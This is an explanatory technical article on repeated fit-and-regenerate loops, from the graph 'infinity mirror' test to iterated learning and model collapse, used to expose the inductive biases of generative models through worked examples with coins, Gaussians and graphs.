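# Repeated fit-and-regenerate loops as a test for hidden biases in generative models

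## What the loop is and what it is meant to expose

A fit-and-regenerate loop tests a generative model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that produces new data. An experimenter fits the model to a dataset, uses it to generate new data, fits it again to those data, and repeats. Each pass is a round, and the sequence of datasets produced in one run is a chain, which starts from the source data. If the model distorts data slightly and always in the same direction, the distortion may go unnoticed in the first copy but be visible by the tenth. How the tenth copy differs from the source is then a clue to what the model does to any data. Researchers have run such loops on models of networks, images and text.

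A generative model is a procedure for producing data, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting means setting the parameters so that the output resembles a given dataset. Sampling, or drawing, means running the procedure to produce new data. A simple example is the bell curve, or Gaussian, which has two parameters, the mean and the variance. To fit it to the heights of a thousand people, we compute the mean and variance of those heights. A computer can then draw as many new heights from the curve as we want. A large language model has billions of parameters and produces text, but the same two steps apply.

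### Inductive bias

Suppose that half of the thousand people are adults and half are small children, so their heights bunch around two values. The fitted bell curve still has a single peak between them, and many of the heights drawn from it, such as 130 centimetres, match nobody in the group. The single peak comes from the choice of a bell curve, not from the data.

An inductive bias is a preference for some patterns over others that comes from the model or its fitting procedure, not from the data. The term also applies to people. *Using category structures to test iterated learning* describes inductive biases as assumptions about the world that lead a learner to choose one hypothesis when several fit the observations equally well. Nobody can learn from finite data without some such assumptions, so a bias is not in itself a defect. Biases become a problem when the model's user does not know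 which ones it has.

With a bell curve, you can work that out on paper. It is much harder with neural networks, as *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018) points out for two families of image generators, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, because the input and output are both distributions over images, which are far too large to tabulate. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) treats diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, and assumes only two biases. Locality means that the model works out each pixel from a small patch around it, and equivariance means that if the input shifts sideways, the output shifts with it. From these two assumptions and the training images, the theory accurately predicts individual outputs. But it covers only networks without attention, a component most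 image generators in use have. Nobody has such a theory for most models, so the remaining option is to run an experiment.

Inductive bias differs from bias in the everyday sense, the unequal treatment of social groups. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures the everyday kind, partly through an "equal-opportunity gap" in how well a language model predicts people's occupations from their biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 under repeated training on human-written text, but reached 15 to 20 in one of the settings where the model trained recursively on synthetic text. So a loop can widen a social gap. However, the gap need not begin as an inductive bias, since a model can learn it from biographies that people wrote. Many inductive biases, such as a preference for a single peak, have no social content.

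### The recursion and the argument for it

The best-known version of the loop concerns graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges: people and friendships, or airports and flights. A graph model extracts some features from a graph and builds new graphs from those features. Write G₀ for the source graph and Θᵢ for the parameters that the model takes from graph Gᵢ. One round is then

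fit Θᵢ to Gᵢ, draw Gᵢ₊₁ from the model with parameters Θᵢ,

and the next round does the same with Gᵢ₊₁. This is the notation of Sikdar, Gonzalez Cedre and colleagues (2020), in *The Infinity Mirror Test for Graph Models*. Only the newest graph enters each fit. Whatever the model failed to carry over in round one is gone, and no later round can look it up.

The idea and the name are a few years older. Aguinaga and Weninger (2016) presented the test at a workshop on mining and learning with graphs, in *The Infinity Mirror Test for Analyzing the Robustness of Graph Generators*. They named it after the novelty item in which two facing mirrors produce a row of ever smaller reflections. In his doctoral dissertation, *Generating Networks by Learning Hyperedge Replacement Grammars*, Aguiñaga (2018) writes that he conceived the test himself, with input from Weninger, his supervisor.

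Researchers usually judge a graph model by generating one graph and overlaying its properties on those of the original, a comparison that does not reveal small deviations. Aguinaga and Weninger therefore asked whether the generated graph holds enough information to serve as the reference itself. If a perfect model were repeatedly fitted to its own output, every copy would be identical to the source except perhaps for the node labels. With a flawed model, the first copy contains a small error, which becomes part of the data for the next fit, so the second copy repeats the error and adds to it. They expected every existing model to degenerate eventually. They wanted to know how fast this happens and, even more, in what manner, because the manner points to the bias.

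Sikdar and colleagues compare the process to saving a JPEG image repeatedly until the compression artifacts show. The comparison fits because the artifacts come from the compression method, not the photograph, but it makes the process sound more orderly than it is. They note that a later error can undo an earlier one, so the distance from the source after many rounds is not the sum of the errors in each round.

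### An example by hand

The degree of a node is the number of its edges. A triangle is three nodes that are all joined to each other. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined to each other. In a friendship network, it measures how often two friends of the same person are also friends with each other. The average over all nodes gives a single value for the whole graph.

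One of the source graphs that Sikdar and colleagues use, Clique-Ring, is artificial, and its nodes, edges and triangles are easy to count. It has 500 groups of four nodes arranged in a ring, for a total of 2,000 nodes. Within each group, every node is joined to every other (a "four-clique"), and one edge links each group to the next. Each clique has 6 edges and the ring adds 500, for a total of 3,500 edges. Each clique contains 4 triangles and the ring edges create no new ones, so there are 2,000 triangles. In every clique, two nodes have only their three clique-mates as neighbours, all joined to each other, so their clustering coefficient is 1. The other two also have a ring edge, which gives them four neighbours. Three of the six pairs of those neighbours are joined, so their coefficient is 0.5. The average over all nodes is 0.75.

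Suppose we now fit an Erdős–Rényi model, the simplest random graph model. Its two parameters are the numbers of nodes and edges, so fitting it means counting both. To generate a new graph, we join each of the 1,999,000 possible pairs of the 2,000 nodes with the same probability, chosen to give 3,500 edges on average. The actual number typically differs from 3,500 by about 60.

The regenerated graph should have about 7 triangles, compared with 2,000 in the source. With n = 2,000 nodes and 3,500 edges, the mean degree d is 2 × 3,500 / 2,000 = 3.5. There are about n³/6 ways to pick three nodes, and any given pair is joined with probability of about d/n, so all three pairs are joined with probability of about (d/n)³. Multiplying the two gives d³/6 = 42.9 / 6, or about 7.

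| Statistic | Clique-Ring (source) | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Edges | 3,500 | about 3,500 | about 3,500 |
| Triangles | 2,000 | about 7 | about 7 |
| Average clustering | 0.75 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Nodes without any edge | 0 | about 60 | about 60 |

A verdict of "stable" or "degenerate" means little unless it names the statistic that was measured. The Erdős–Rényi model preserves what it has parameters for and replaces everything else with its own default, which is a graph with almost no triangles. After ten rounds the edge count is still close to the original, but almost all the triangles are lost in the first round. The chains that Sikdar and colleagues ran behave as this arithmetic predicts, with a nearly constant edge count and an immediate fall in clustering.

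In this example, rounds two to ten added nothing because the triangles were already gone in the first copy. A single comparison using the right statistic would have revealed their loss with a tenth of the work.

Repetition is useful when the error in each round is small. Suppose a different model produces 2 percent too many edges every time. Its first copy of Clique-Ring has about 3,570 edges, an excess of 70. If a single draw varies by about 60 edges through chance alone, that excess can't be distinguished from chance. After ten rounds, the excess has compounded to about 22 percent, or some 770 edges. Chance variation has grown only to roughly 200 edges, because chance errors partly cancel, so the bias is now easy to detect. Sikdar and colleagues give a real example with the Kronecker model, which builds a large graph by multiplying a small matrix with itself many times. When they fitted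 the model to a network of airline flights, the first copy had a degree distribution much like the original's, but within seven rounds the distribution had visibly spread out.

### Retrained and frozen loops

The loops described so far are retrained loops, which fit the model's parameters anew in every round. A frozen loop keeps the model fixed and feeds its output back in as its next input. For example, one can pass a photograph back and forth between an image model that turns horses into zebras and another that turns zebras into horses, and see what it eventually becomes.

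Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) ran both kinds of loop on diffusion models in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*. In the retrained loops, they trained a new model from scratch each round on the previous model's images. In the frozen loop, they trained one model on the original images and did not retrain it. That model generated images to match lists of image features. A separate classifier extracted features from the generated images, and those features became the input for the next round.

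The idea comes from Alvin Lucier's sound art piece *I Am Sitting in a Room* (1969). Lucier recorded himself speaking, played the tape in the room, recorded the playback, and repeated the process with each new recording until the room's resonant tones had replaced the words. The room stays the same throughout, so the piece is a frozen loop, and what remains audible at the end depends more on the room and the equipment than on what he said.

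Drift in a retrained loop comes from the type of model and its fitting procedure, and the source data affect it only through what earlier rounds passed on. Drift in a frozen loop comes from one particular trained model, including everything it learned from its training data. If a frozen image generator ends up producing lighthouses, the loop alone cannot show whether the architecture favours lighthouses or the training set was full of them.

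Some set-ups fall in between. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tune a language model on the latest generated text in every round, but they always start from the same pretrained model, so only the text passes from round to round. This is a retrained loop by the definition above, although the preferences it exposes include those the model acquired in its original pretraining.

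### Two neighbouring ideas

Iterated learning is the same recursion with learners in place of fitted models, and cognitive scientists have studied it for decades. One person learns from examples, then produces new ones for the next person to learn from. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described early versions in his book *Remembering* (1932). He asked people to reproduce a story or a picture from memory and handed each reproduction to the next person. According to *Iterated learning*, by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, he concluded that the reproductions moved towards the participants' biases. Guo and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which participants learned functions from one another. Within four generations, the chains of participants had settled on a rising straight line, whatever function they started from. A proof shows that, under certain assumptions,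 such chains converge to what the learners believed before they saw any data.

Research on model collapse treats the same loop as a hazard. Text and images made by AI end up on the internet, developers train new models on them, and those models produce the next batch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which reports that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) defines collapse as systematic drift away from the target distribution when models retrain repeatedly on their own outputs. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers, some of which conflict. Two research teams, for example, disagreed about the same curve, in which an image generator's error doubled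 by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called it collapse because the error had risen at all, and the other said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Researchers who run the loop as a diagnosis want to know what a particular model does to data, rather than how languages evolve or how good future models will be. This changes what counts as a sound experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues object that many collapse studies delete all earlier data after each round and train only on the previous model's output, which they consider unrealistic. That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but a diagnosis needs the deletion, because fresh source data in every round would keep pulling the chain back and hide the bias that the loop is meant to expose. Researchers making a diagnosis also have to report the direction in which the data moved, such as towards more edges or fewer,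 or towards one peak or two, while for a forecast they can just report how much quality fell.

This use has precedents in research on both people and machines. Griffiths and colleagues used iterated learning to find people's biases, building the questions for each trial from the answers to the previous one. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) builds on the collapse literature but deliberately reverses its purpose, running a frozen loop on a finished model as a privacy audit. The rationale is that examples the model has memorised may persist under repeated regeneration while others drift away.

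## What repeated refitting converges to

A loop can expose a model's biases only if the model, rather than the source data, determines where the chain ends. This is true of only some models. Models of coin flips and bell curves are simple enough to work out in full, and because we choose their biases ourselves, we can check whether the loop recovers them, which it often doesn't. Two models with the same biases can end in opposite places if they use different rules to estimate parameters from data.

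### The loop as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. A fit-and-regenerate loop is a Markov chain if each round uses only the newest dataset and the fitting and sampling procedures never change.

Suppose a model has two possible parameter settings, A and B. In each round, a model at A has a 10 percent chance of moving to B, and a model at B has a 30 percent chance of moving to A. If 75 of 100 chains are at A and 25 are at B, an average of 7.5 will move in each direction in the next round, so the expected split stays at 75 to 25. This split is the stationary distribution. Individual chains keep switching between A and B even after the proportions settle.

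Any other split moves towards 75 to 25. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, so after ten rounds less than 1 percent of it remains and the starting point hardly matters. If we make both switching chances a hundred times smaller, the stationary distribution is still 75 to 25, but the factor is 0.996. After ten rounds, 96 percent of the gap remains, so the split still reflects the source data almost entirely.

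In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) derive these formulas for a chain of people in which each person learns one of two languages from the previous person. They also state that for the starting state to stop mattering, the chain must be ergodic, meaning it can reach every state from every other and does not cycle through them on a fixed schedule. A chain usually fails this condition because it has a sink, a state that it enters and never leaves. With two sinks, the starting state affects which one the chain ends up in.

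### Fitting by drawing from the posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a preference takes the form of a prior, a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h before any data come in. For a generative model, a hypothesis is a setting of the parameters. The likelihood P(d|h) is the probability that hypothesis h produces dataset d. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data:

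P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d),

where P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

The posterior gives a probability for every hypothesis, but a fit produces only one. Griffiths and Kalish prove that if each fit draws its hypothesis at random in proportion to the posterior, the stationary distribution of the loop is the prior.

To prove that the chain converges to the prior, suppose the current hypothesis h already follows it. We generate data d from h, so the pair (h, d) has probability P(d|h) P(h), and the data on their own have probability P(d). We then draw a new hypothesis h′ from the posterior P(h′|d). The pair (h′, d) has probability P(h′|d) P(d), which equals P(d|h′) P(h′) by Bayes' rule. Summing over all possible datasets gives P(h′), because the likelihoods sum to 1. The new hypothesis therefore follows the prior too, which makes the prior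 a stationary distribution of the chain. If the chain is ergodic, it has no other stationary distribution, so it converges to the prior from any start.

This procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, which statisticians had long used. A Gibbs sampler draws from a joint distribution of several variables by redrawing each in turn while holding the others at their current values. Here, fitting redraws the hypothesis given the data, and generating redraws the data given the hypothesis. As Griffiths and Kalish point out, known results on Gibbs samplers therefore apply, including that the distance to the prior shrinks geometrically. Put more simply, the chain converges to the prior because the prior enters in every round, while the source data enter only once.

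The distribution of the generated data also converges to what we would get by picking a hypothesis from the prior and generating data from it, regardless of the original source.

### A coin, and why speed is a poor measure of bias

Suppose the model is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. We generate data by tossing it N times and fit the model by inferring the probability of heads from the number of heads, x.

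The Beta distribution is a convenient family of priors for this problem. Its two parameters act roughly like counts of imaginary heads and tails added to the real ones. Beta(1,1) makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. With this prior, the posterior after x heads in N tosses is Beta(1 + x, 1 + N − x), with mean (x + 1)/(N + 2).

If the current coin has probability θ of heads, x is Nθ on average. The expected probability in the next round is therefore (Nθ + 1)/(N + 2). The prior mean is 0.5, and subtracting it gives

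expected next gap = N/(N + 2) × current gap.

A starting value of 0.9 is 0.4 away from 0.5. Each round multiplies this gap by 10/12 with ten tosses per round, and by 100/102 with a hundred.

| Expected probability of heads | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Round 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Round 10 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Round 50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Round 100 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Both columns have the same prior and end point, but the chain with N = 100 needs about 92 rounds to get as far as the chain with N = 10 gets in ten. The speed of drift therefore does not measure the strength of the bias. A much stronger prior can produce the same speed. With Beta(10,10), which concentrates around 0.5, and 100 tosses per round, the gap is multiplied by 100/120 each round, the same factor as for Beta(1,1) with ten tosses. We could still work back to the prior for a coin, because we know N and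 the form of the prior, but nobody knows the equivalent of either for a neural network.

The stationary distribution is Beta(1,1), so after many rounds a single chain is equally likely to be near 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and it keeps moving. The coins therefore do not become fair, even though the expected value is 0.5. The prior can be seen in the spread of many chains, or of one long chain, but not in a single final dataset.

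The coin example also shows why repetition helps. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, a learner with a Beta(1,1) prior has a posterior mean of 0.89, and one with a Beta(5,5) prior has 0.86. A single fit barely separates the two learners, although their chains converge to very different distributions. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, make this argument and test it on people who learned words for objects. One generation's answers revealed no preference for using a single word consistently, but the preference was clear after a few generations.

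### The same prior with a different rule

Most fitting procedures do not draw from a posterior. The most common alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For the coin, the estimate is the share of heads, x/N.

The expected share of heads in the next round equals the current probability θ, so the average over many chains stays constant even though individual chains change. At any θ between 0 and 1, there is some chance that all N tosses come up the same. The fitted probability is then 0 or 1, and every later toss gives that same result. Every chain eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

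Each chain ends at either 1 (only heads) or 0 (only tails). If p is the probability of ending at 1, the expected end value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Because the average stays constant, p must equal the starting value. Of 100 chains that start at 0.9, about 90 end with only heads and about 10 with only tails.

How long this takes again depends on N. Each round multiplies the product θ(1 − θ), which is zero at both sinks, by 1 − 1/N on average. After ten rounds, an average of 35 percent of it remains when N = 10, and 90 percent when N = 100.

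A maximum-likelihood learner has no preference for any coin, but its chains that start at 0.5 end equally often at 0 and 1. Someone who assumed posterior sampling would mistake this for a strong prior belief in extreme coins. Cui and Yu (2025), who derive the end probabilities above in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, raise this objection to priors that other researchers had inferred from language-model chains. They call the result a "false prior". It depends on where the chain starts, whereas a chain that samples from the posterior ends in the same distribution from any starting point.

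Under the prior Beta(1,1), the peak of the posterior is x/N, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. So a learner that draws from the posterior and one that takes its peak can share the same prior, likelihood and data, and differ only in how they choose an estimate from the posterior. A third option is to take the posterior mean every time. Reali and Griffiths connect that case to the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in population genetics in which the frequency of a gene variant drifts by chance while mutation keeps reintroducing lost variants. The prior acts like mutation and prevents the chain from getting stuck.

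| Rule for choosing the coin (prior Beta(1,1), N = 10) | Expected value after ten rounds from 0.9 | Distribution of chains in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the posterior | 0.56 | Flat from 0 to 1 |
| Take the posterior mean | 0.56 | A broad hump around 0.5 |
| Take the posterior peak | 0.90 | 90 percent at 1, 10 percent at 0 |

Only the first rule returns the prior. The posterior mean drifts at the same average speed but converges to the wrong distribution, which can even reverse the prior's preference. For example, the prior Beta(0.75, 0.75) mildly favours extreme coins, but with N = 10, the approximation that Reali and Griffiths take from population genetics gives a final distribution that favours fair ones.

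### Picking the most probable hypothesis

Choosing the peak of the posterior is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. It reduces to maximum likelihood when the prior is flat. Otherwise, the loop's end point reflects the prior, but in distorted form.

Griffiths and Kalish work this out for their two languages. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5 percent of the time, each learner hears a single example, and the prior probability of language 1 is 60 percent. Learners who sample end up speaking language 1 in 60 percent of cases, as the theorem requires. For learners who pick the more probable language, the formulas give 95 percent. Raising the prior to 90 percent raises the first figure to 90 percent and leaves the second at 95 percent.

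The size of the learner's preference does not affect the result. When an example fits both languages equally well, the learner picks language 1 every time, whether the prior favours it by 60 to 40 or by 90 to 10. When an example does distinguish the languages, it favours one of them by 19 to 1, which is enough to override either prior. If the two languages disagree about every object, every example overrides the prior, so the chain ends at 50 percent for both priors and does not reveal the preference at all.

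Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths studied a larger version in a 2007 paper on innateness and culture in language. The numbers below come from an earlier conference version, *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths. A language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as the patterns by which verbs form their past tense, so there are 256 possible languages. Four are fully regular, with all meanings in the same class, and 24 are fully irregular, with every meaning in a different class. The prior makes each fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as each fully irregular one. Every learner hears m examples, 5 percent of which contain an error, and picks the most probable language.

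| | Share of the four regular languages |
|---|---|
| Prior | 2 percent |
| End state, m = 10 | 58 percent |
| End state, m = 6 | 70 percent |
| End state, m = 3 | 84 percent |

A slight preference has become an overwhelming one, and the effect is stronger when each learner gets fewer examples. For learners who sample, the number of examples would not affect the end state. Dowman and colleagues add that the end state often depends on the order in which the prior ranks the languages and not on the prior's strength. In *Simulating Language 8*, a lecture on the 2007 results, Kirby compares two priors. One favours each regular language over each fully irregular one by 24 to 1, and the other by less than 1.2 to 1. He concludes that the strength of the regularity in the end state does not depend on the strength of the preference.

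For larger problems there is only an approximate result. Griffiths and Kalish show that a MAP chain is a special case of stochastic EM, an algorithm that alternates between filling in missing data at random and refitting. Based on known results about stochastic EM, the chain should stay near the peak of the prior, with a wider spread the more the fit changes from round to round. If a model's fitting procedure resembles MAP estimation, the end of a chain is therefore decent evidence of which pattern the model is biased towards, but poor evidence of how strong that bias is.

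Regularisation, a penalty that training adds to keep a model simple, behaves in the same way. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses predictive models that retrain on outcomes they have influenced themselves. Part of each outcome is a stable outside signal, with weight α, and part repeats the model's previous prediction, with weight β. With a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, each round gives

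new prediction = (α × signal + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

A loop that trains only on its own output has α = 0 and β = 1. Whatever the source data were, its predictions shrink by a factor of 1 + δ each round and converge to zero, the value the penalty favours. If a tenth of the data instead comes from outside (α = 0.1, β = 0.9) and δ = 0.01, the chain settles at 0.1/0.11, or 91 percent of the outside signal. The starting point still stops mattering, but this small share of outside data hides nearly all of the penalty's preference for zero.

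### A bell curve that shrinks

The Gaussian gives a more troublesome example, because its chains tend to move in one direction without any preference behind the movement.

One such loop fits a Gaussian to n values, draws n new values from it, and repeats. Each fit estimates the variance by adding up the squared distances from the mean and dividing by n − 1, the standard correction that makes the estimate right on average. The expected variance therefore stays at its original value in every round.

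The variance of a typical chain still shrinks. Each round multiplies the variance by 1 + r, where r is a random error with mean 0 and variance 2/(n − 1). With n = 100, r is typically about 14 percent in either direction. A rise of 14 percent followed by a fall of 14 percent leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance, so equal rises and falls don't cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for small r, ln(1 + r) is about r − r²/2. Since r averages zero and r²/2 averages 1/(n − 1), the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(n − 1) per round on average. After 100 rounds with n = 100, it has typically fallen by about 100/99, which leaves a variance of e^(−1.01), or about 36 percent of the original.

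The average variance stays constant because the variance of a few chains grows enormously. After 100 rounds, about a quarter of the chains have a larger variance than they started with. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 chains for a close variant in which the mean is known, with n = 100 and a starting variance of 1. Roughly 10 percent of the chains had a variance below 0.05 after 100 rounds, and more than 70 percent did after 500. The largest variance after 500 rounds exceeded 10,000. Averaging the variance over a very large number of chains would therefore show no drift, even though the average of its logarithm would fall steeply.

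This decline comes entirely from sampling noise. It disappears as n grows, and no part of the fitting procedure favours narrow curves. So even if most chains move in the same direction, that does not prove a bias. If we had divided by n instead of n − 1, as maximum likelihood does, there would also be a real bias, because each estimate would be 1 percent too small on average. The typical variance after 100 rounds would then be about 13 percent of the original, with noise and bias contributing about equally to the fall.

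### Steps that lean and steps that cancel

Xu and colleagues describe the process as a random walk in which each refit moves the parameters one step. The sample size determines how long the steps are, and the estimation method determines whether they tend to go in a particular direction.

The simplest case is a Gaussian with known variance 1, where only the mean is fitted. Each round adds 1/n to the expected squared error, where n is the number of samples per round. With n = 100, the mean after 100 rounds is typically one standard deviation from the truth, and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

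A constant bias accumulates faster than random noise, which is why the surplus edges in the Clique-Ring example eventually stood out from chance. After T rounds, the bias has moved the chain by T times its size, while noise has moved it by about √T times the size of a single random step. If the bias is a tenth of a random step, its total effect is almost undetectable after 10 rounds, equal to that of the noise after 100, and twice as large after 400.

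Forecasters can use the same arithmetic to keep a chain from drifting without limit. If the steps cancel, the sample only needs to grow somewhat faster than in proportion to the round number, because the squared steps then have a finite sum. Xu and colleagues also consider an estimator with a bias of 1/√n. In that case the steps themselves must have a finite sum, which requires the sample to grow faster than the square of the round number. A diagnosis needs samples that don't grow at either rate, because such growth suppresses the drift that the experimenter hopes to see.

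### What trained networks do to the assumptions

The theorem about the prior applies only when every round uses the same prior and likelihood, the likelihood correctly describes how the data arise, each fit draws from the posterior, and the chain is ergodic. Neural networks meet only some of these conditions.

Posterior sampling is the assumption that neural networks most clearly violate. Training usually uses gradient descent to search for one good setting of the parameters, and Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. Random starting weights and a random order of examples add variation, but nothing guarantees that the variation matches a posterior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, write that neural networks are "still far from being idealized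 Bayesian learners". They instead run the loop through prompts, without updating the model's weights, and assume that a language model's response to examples in its prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Tests of that assumption on language models have given mixed results.

A shared prior is easier to arrange. Rounds approximately share a prior if each one trains the same architecture with the same settings from the same starting point, as when Guo, Wu and Yiu return to one pretrained model each time. This fails if training continues from the previous round's weights, because those weights contain information about older data and the next round then depends on more than the newest dataset.

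The proof requires the likelihood that generates the data to equal the one the learner uses in Bayes' rule, a condition that is easy to overlook. Sampler settings can make the two differ. Many people run language models at a temperature below 1, which favours the likelier options. The sampler raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the probabilities before rescaling. If a coin starts with a 0.6 chance of heads and the learner fits it by maximum likelihood to unlimited tosses, the fitted probability goes from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, and passes 0.99 in the fourth round. The temperature causes all of this drift, because the chain has no sampling noise and the learner has no preference. Zhu and Griffiths fixed the temperature at 1 to stay consistent with sampling from the posterior.

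Ergodicity fails wherever a model can permanently lose something. A graph model fitted to a graph without edges will usually generate more graphs without edges, and a language model trained on text that lacks a rare word is unlikely to produce it. Even when a chain is ergodic in theory, it may still be far from its stationary distribution after ten or twenty rounds, like the slow two-state chain above. A short chain can still show the direction of movement.

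### The sources of drift

Four things can move a chain, and the examples separate them by how they respond to the size of the sample in each round.

| Source of drift | Example | With a larger sample per round |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, or another lean in the fit | Coin moving towards 0.5 | Usually weaker |
| Restricted model family | Erdős–Rényi graphs losing their triangles | Unchanged, mostly in round 1 |
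| Sampling noise | Coin stuck at 0 or 1, shrinking Gaussian | Weaker |
| Sampler settings | Coin at low temperature | Unchanged, in every round |

A restricted family is a set of models that cannot represent the source data, such as a single bell curve for heights with two peaks. It typically causes one large jump. From the second round on, the data come from a member of the family, so with enough data a sound fit recovers that member and the chain stops moving. If a chain keeps drifting at a steady rate even with very large samples, the family alone cannot be the cause. The most likely causes are then the sampler settings or a fitting method that fails to recover the parameters that generated its data.

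Prior and noise are harder to tell apart, since the effects of both fade as the sample grows. For the coin that samples from its posterior, they fade together, so a larger sample mostly slows the chain down. Varying the starting point is more informative. Chains governed by a prior move towards the same distribution from different sources, while the maximum-likelihood coin ends at heads or tails in proportions determined by its source. But convergence from different sources doesn't prove a preference, because the shrinking Gaussian loses its variance from every start without a prior. The practical tests under "Finding the cause when a chain drifts" therefore vary more than one thing at a time.

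## Setting up the chain

How a chain is set up determines whether a bias builds up from round to round or stays too small to see. Most of the choices below apply to every loop, but the ones about refitting don't apply to frozen loops.

### Source data

Most chains start from real data, since that is what people want to model. Aguinaga and Weninger used six real networks, from a roundworm's nervous system with 269 nodes to a co-authorship network with 317,080, because a model can stay stable on one kind of graph and degenerate on another. But nobody has a full description of real data, so it can be hard to say what a chain has lost.

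Artificial data make losses easy to check. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, started from 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". A program can check whether a new expression is well formed and whether it is true, which no program can do reliably for a news article. Guo and colleagues ran chains from ordinary text and from text generated with an artificial grammar, in which every past tense ends in "-ed". One measure of structure rose at first in the chains from ordinary text, perhaps only because the model was removing irregularities. The measure also rose in the chains from artificial text, which had no irregularities to remove, and this is evidence against that explanation.

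The source data can also come from a model in the same family as the model being tested. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a chain of linear regressions whose source data come from a linear model with known coefficients. Because the family contains the true model, the chain cannot make the large first-round jump that occurs when a family is too restricted to represent the source. For a neural network, an evaluator can get nearly the same effect by treating the first generated dataset as the source.

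It is worth checking whether a model wrote the source data, because the chain would then start with that model's preferences already in it. The language-model chains of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, for example, start from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### What to carry forward

Under replacement, each fit uses only the newest samples. Under accumulation, the new samples join all earlier data, including the source. A mixed regime combines generated and real data in every round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mix as

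training data = (1 − λ) × real data + λ × model output,

where λ is the generated share. Setting λ to 1 gives replacement.

Suppose a model shifts the average of its data by one unit every time it is fitted and sampled, with no noise. The table shows how far the newest samples are from the source.

| Carried forward | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only new samples (replace) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
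| All samples so far (accumulate) | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 90% new samples, 10% source data | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 50% new samples, 50% source data | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Last training set with a tenth swapped for new samples | 1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out that the original data make up only 1/G of an accumulated pool by generation G. The shift still grows very slowly, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, because each new batch is also a shrinking part of the pool.

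Accumulation suppresses noise even more. In the regression chain of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, each round of replacement adds the same amount to the expected squared error, so the error grows without limit. Under accumulation, round i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first addition. The bell curve that shrinks under replacement hardly shrinks under accumulation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula from earlier work that puts the curve's average long-run variance at 98 percent of the original for 100 samples per round. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some models degrade severely even with all past data in the training set.

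For a diagnosis, replacement is usually the right choice. Briesch and colleagues included it among their four regimes because it shows the most extreme changes, although they expected real datasets to retain the original data. A mixed regime can be misleading. In the rows with 10 and 50 percent source data, the chain levels off at a point that depends on the mix, even though the model is just as biased. The last row adds no new real data, so its drift never levels off, but it is only a tenth as fast.

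Another advantage of replacement is that the training set stays the same size. Accumulation enlarges it every round, which usually also means more training steps. To separate the effect of dataset size from that of keeping earlier data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version with replacement in which the purely synthetic dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. The model still got worse, but more slowly than with a fixed-size dataset.

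The kind of forecast Schaeffer and colleagues have in mind requires using the same data mix as the training pipeline being studied, rather than replacing the data at each generation.

Whatever the regime, samples should go into the next round unfiltered. Qiao and colleagues prove for Gaussians that if each round keeps only the samples closest to some target, the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even under accumulation, so the end point reflects the filter. Removing duplicates or malformed outputs is also filtering, so it is better to count them and leave them in.

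### What to refit

Each fit can start from random weights, from one fixed pretrained model, or from the previous round's model.

When each round starts from random weights, the rounds share only the data, the architecture and the training recipe. Vats and colleagues trained their image models this way. Briesch and colleagues did the same with a language model of 10.6 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch 50 times in one chain.

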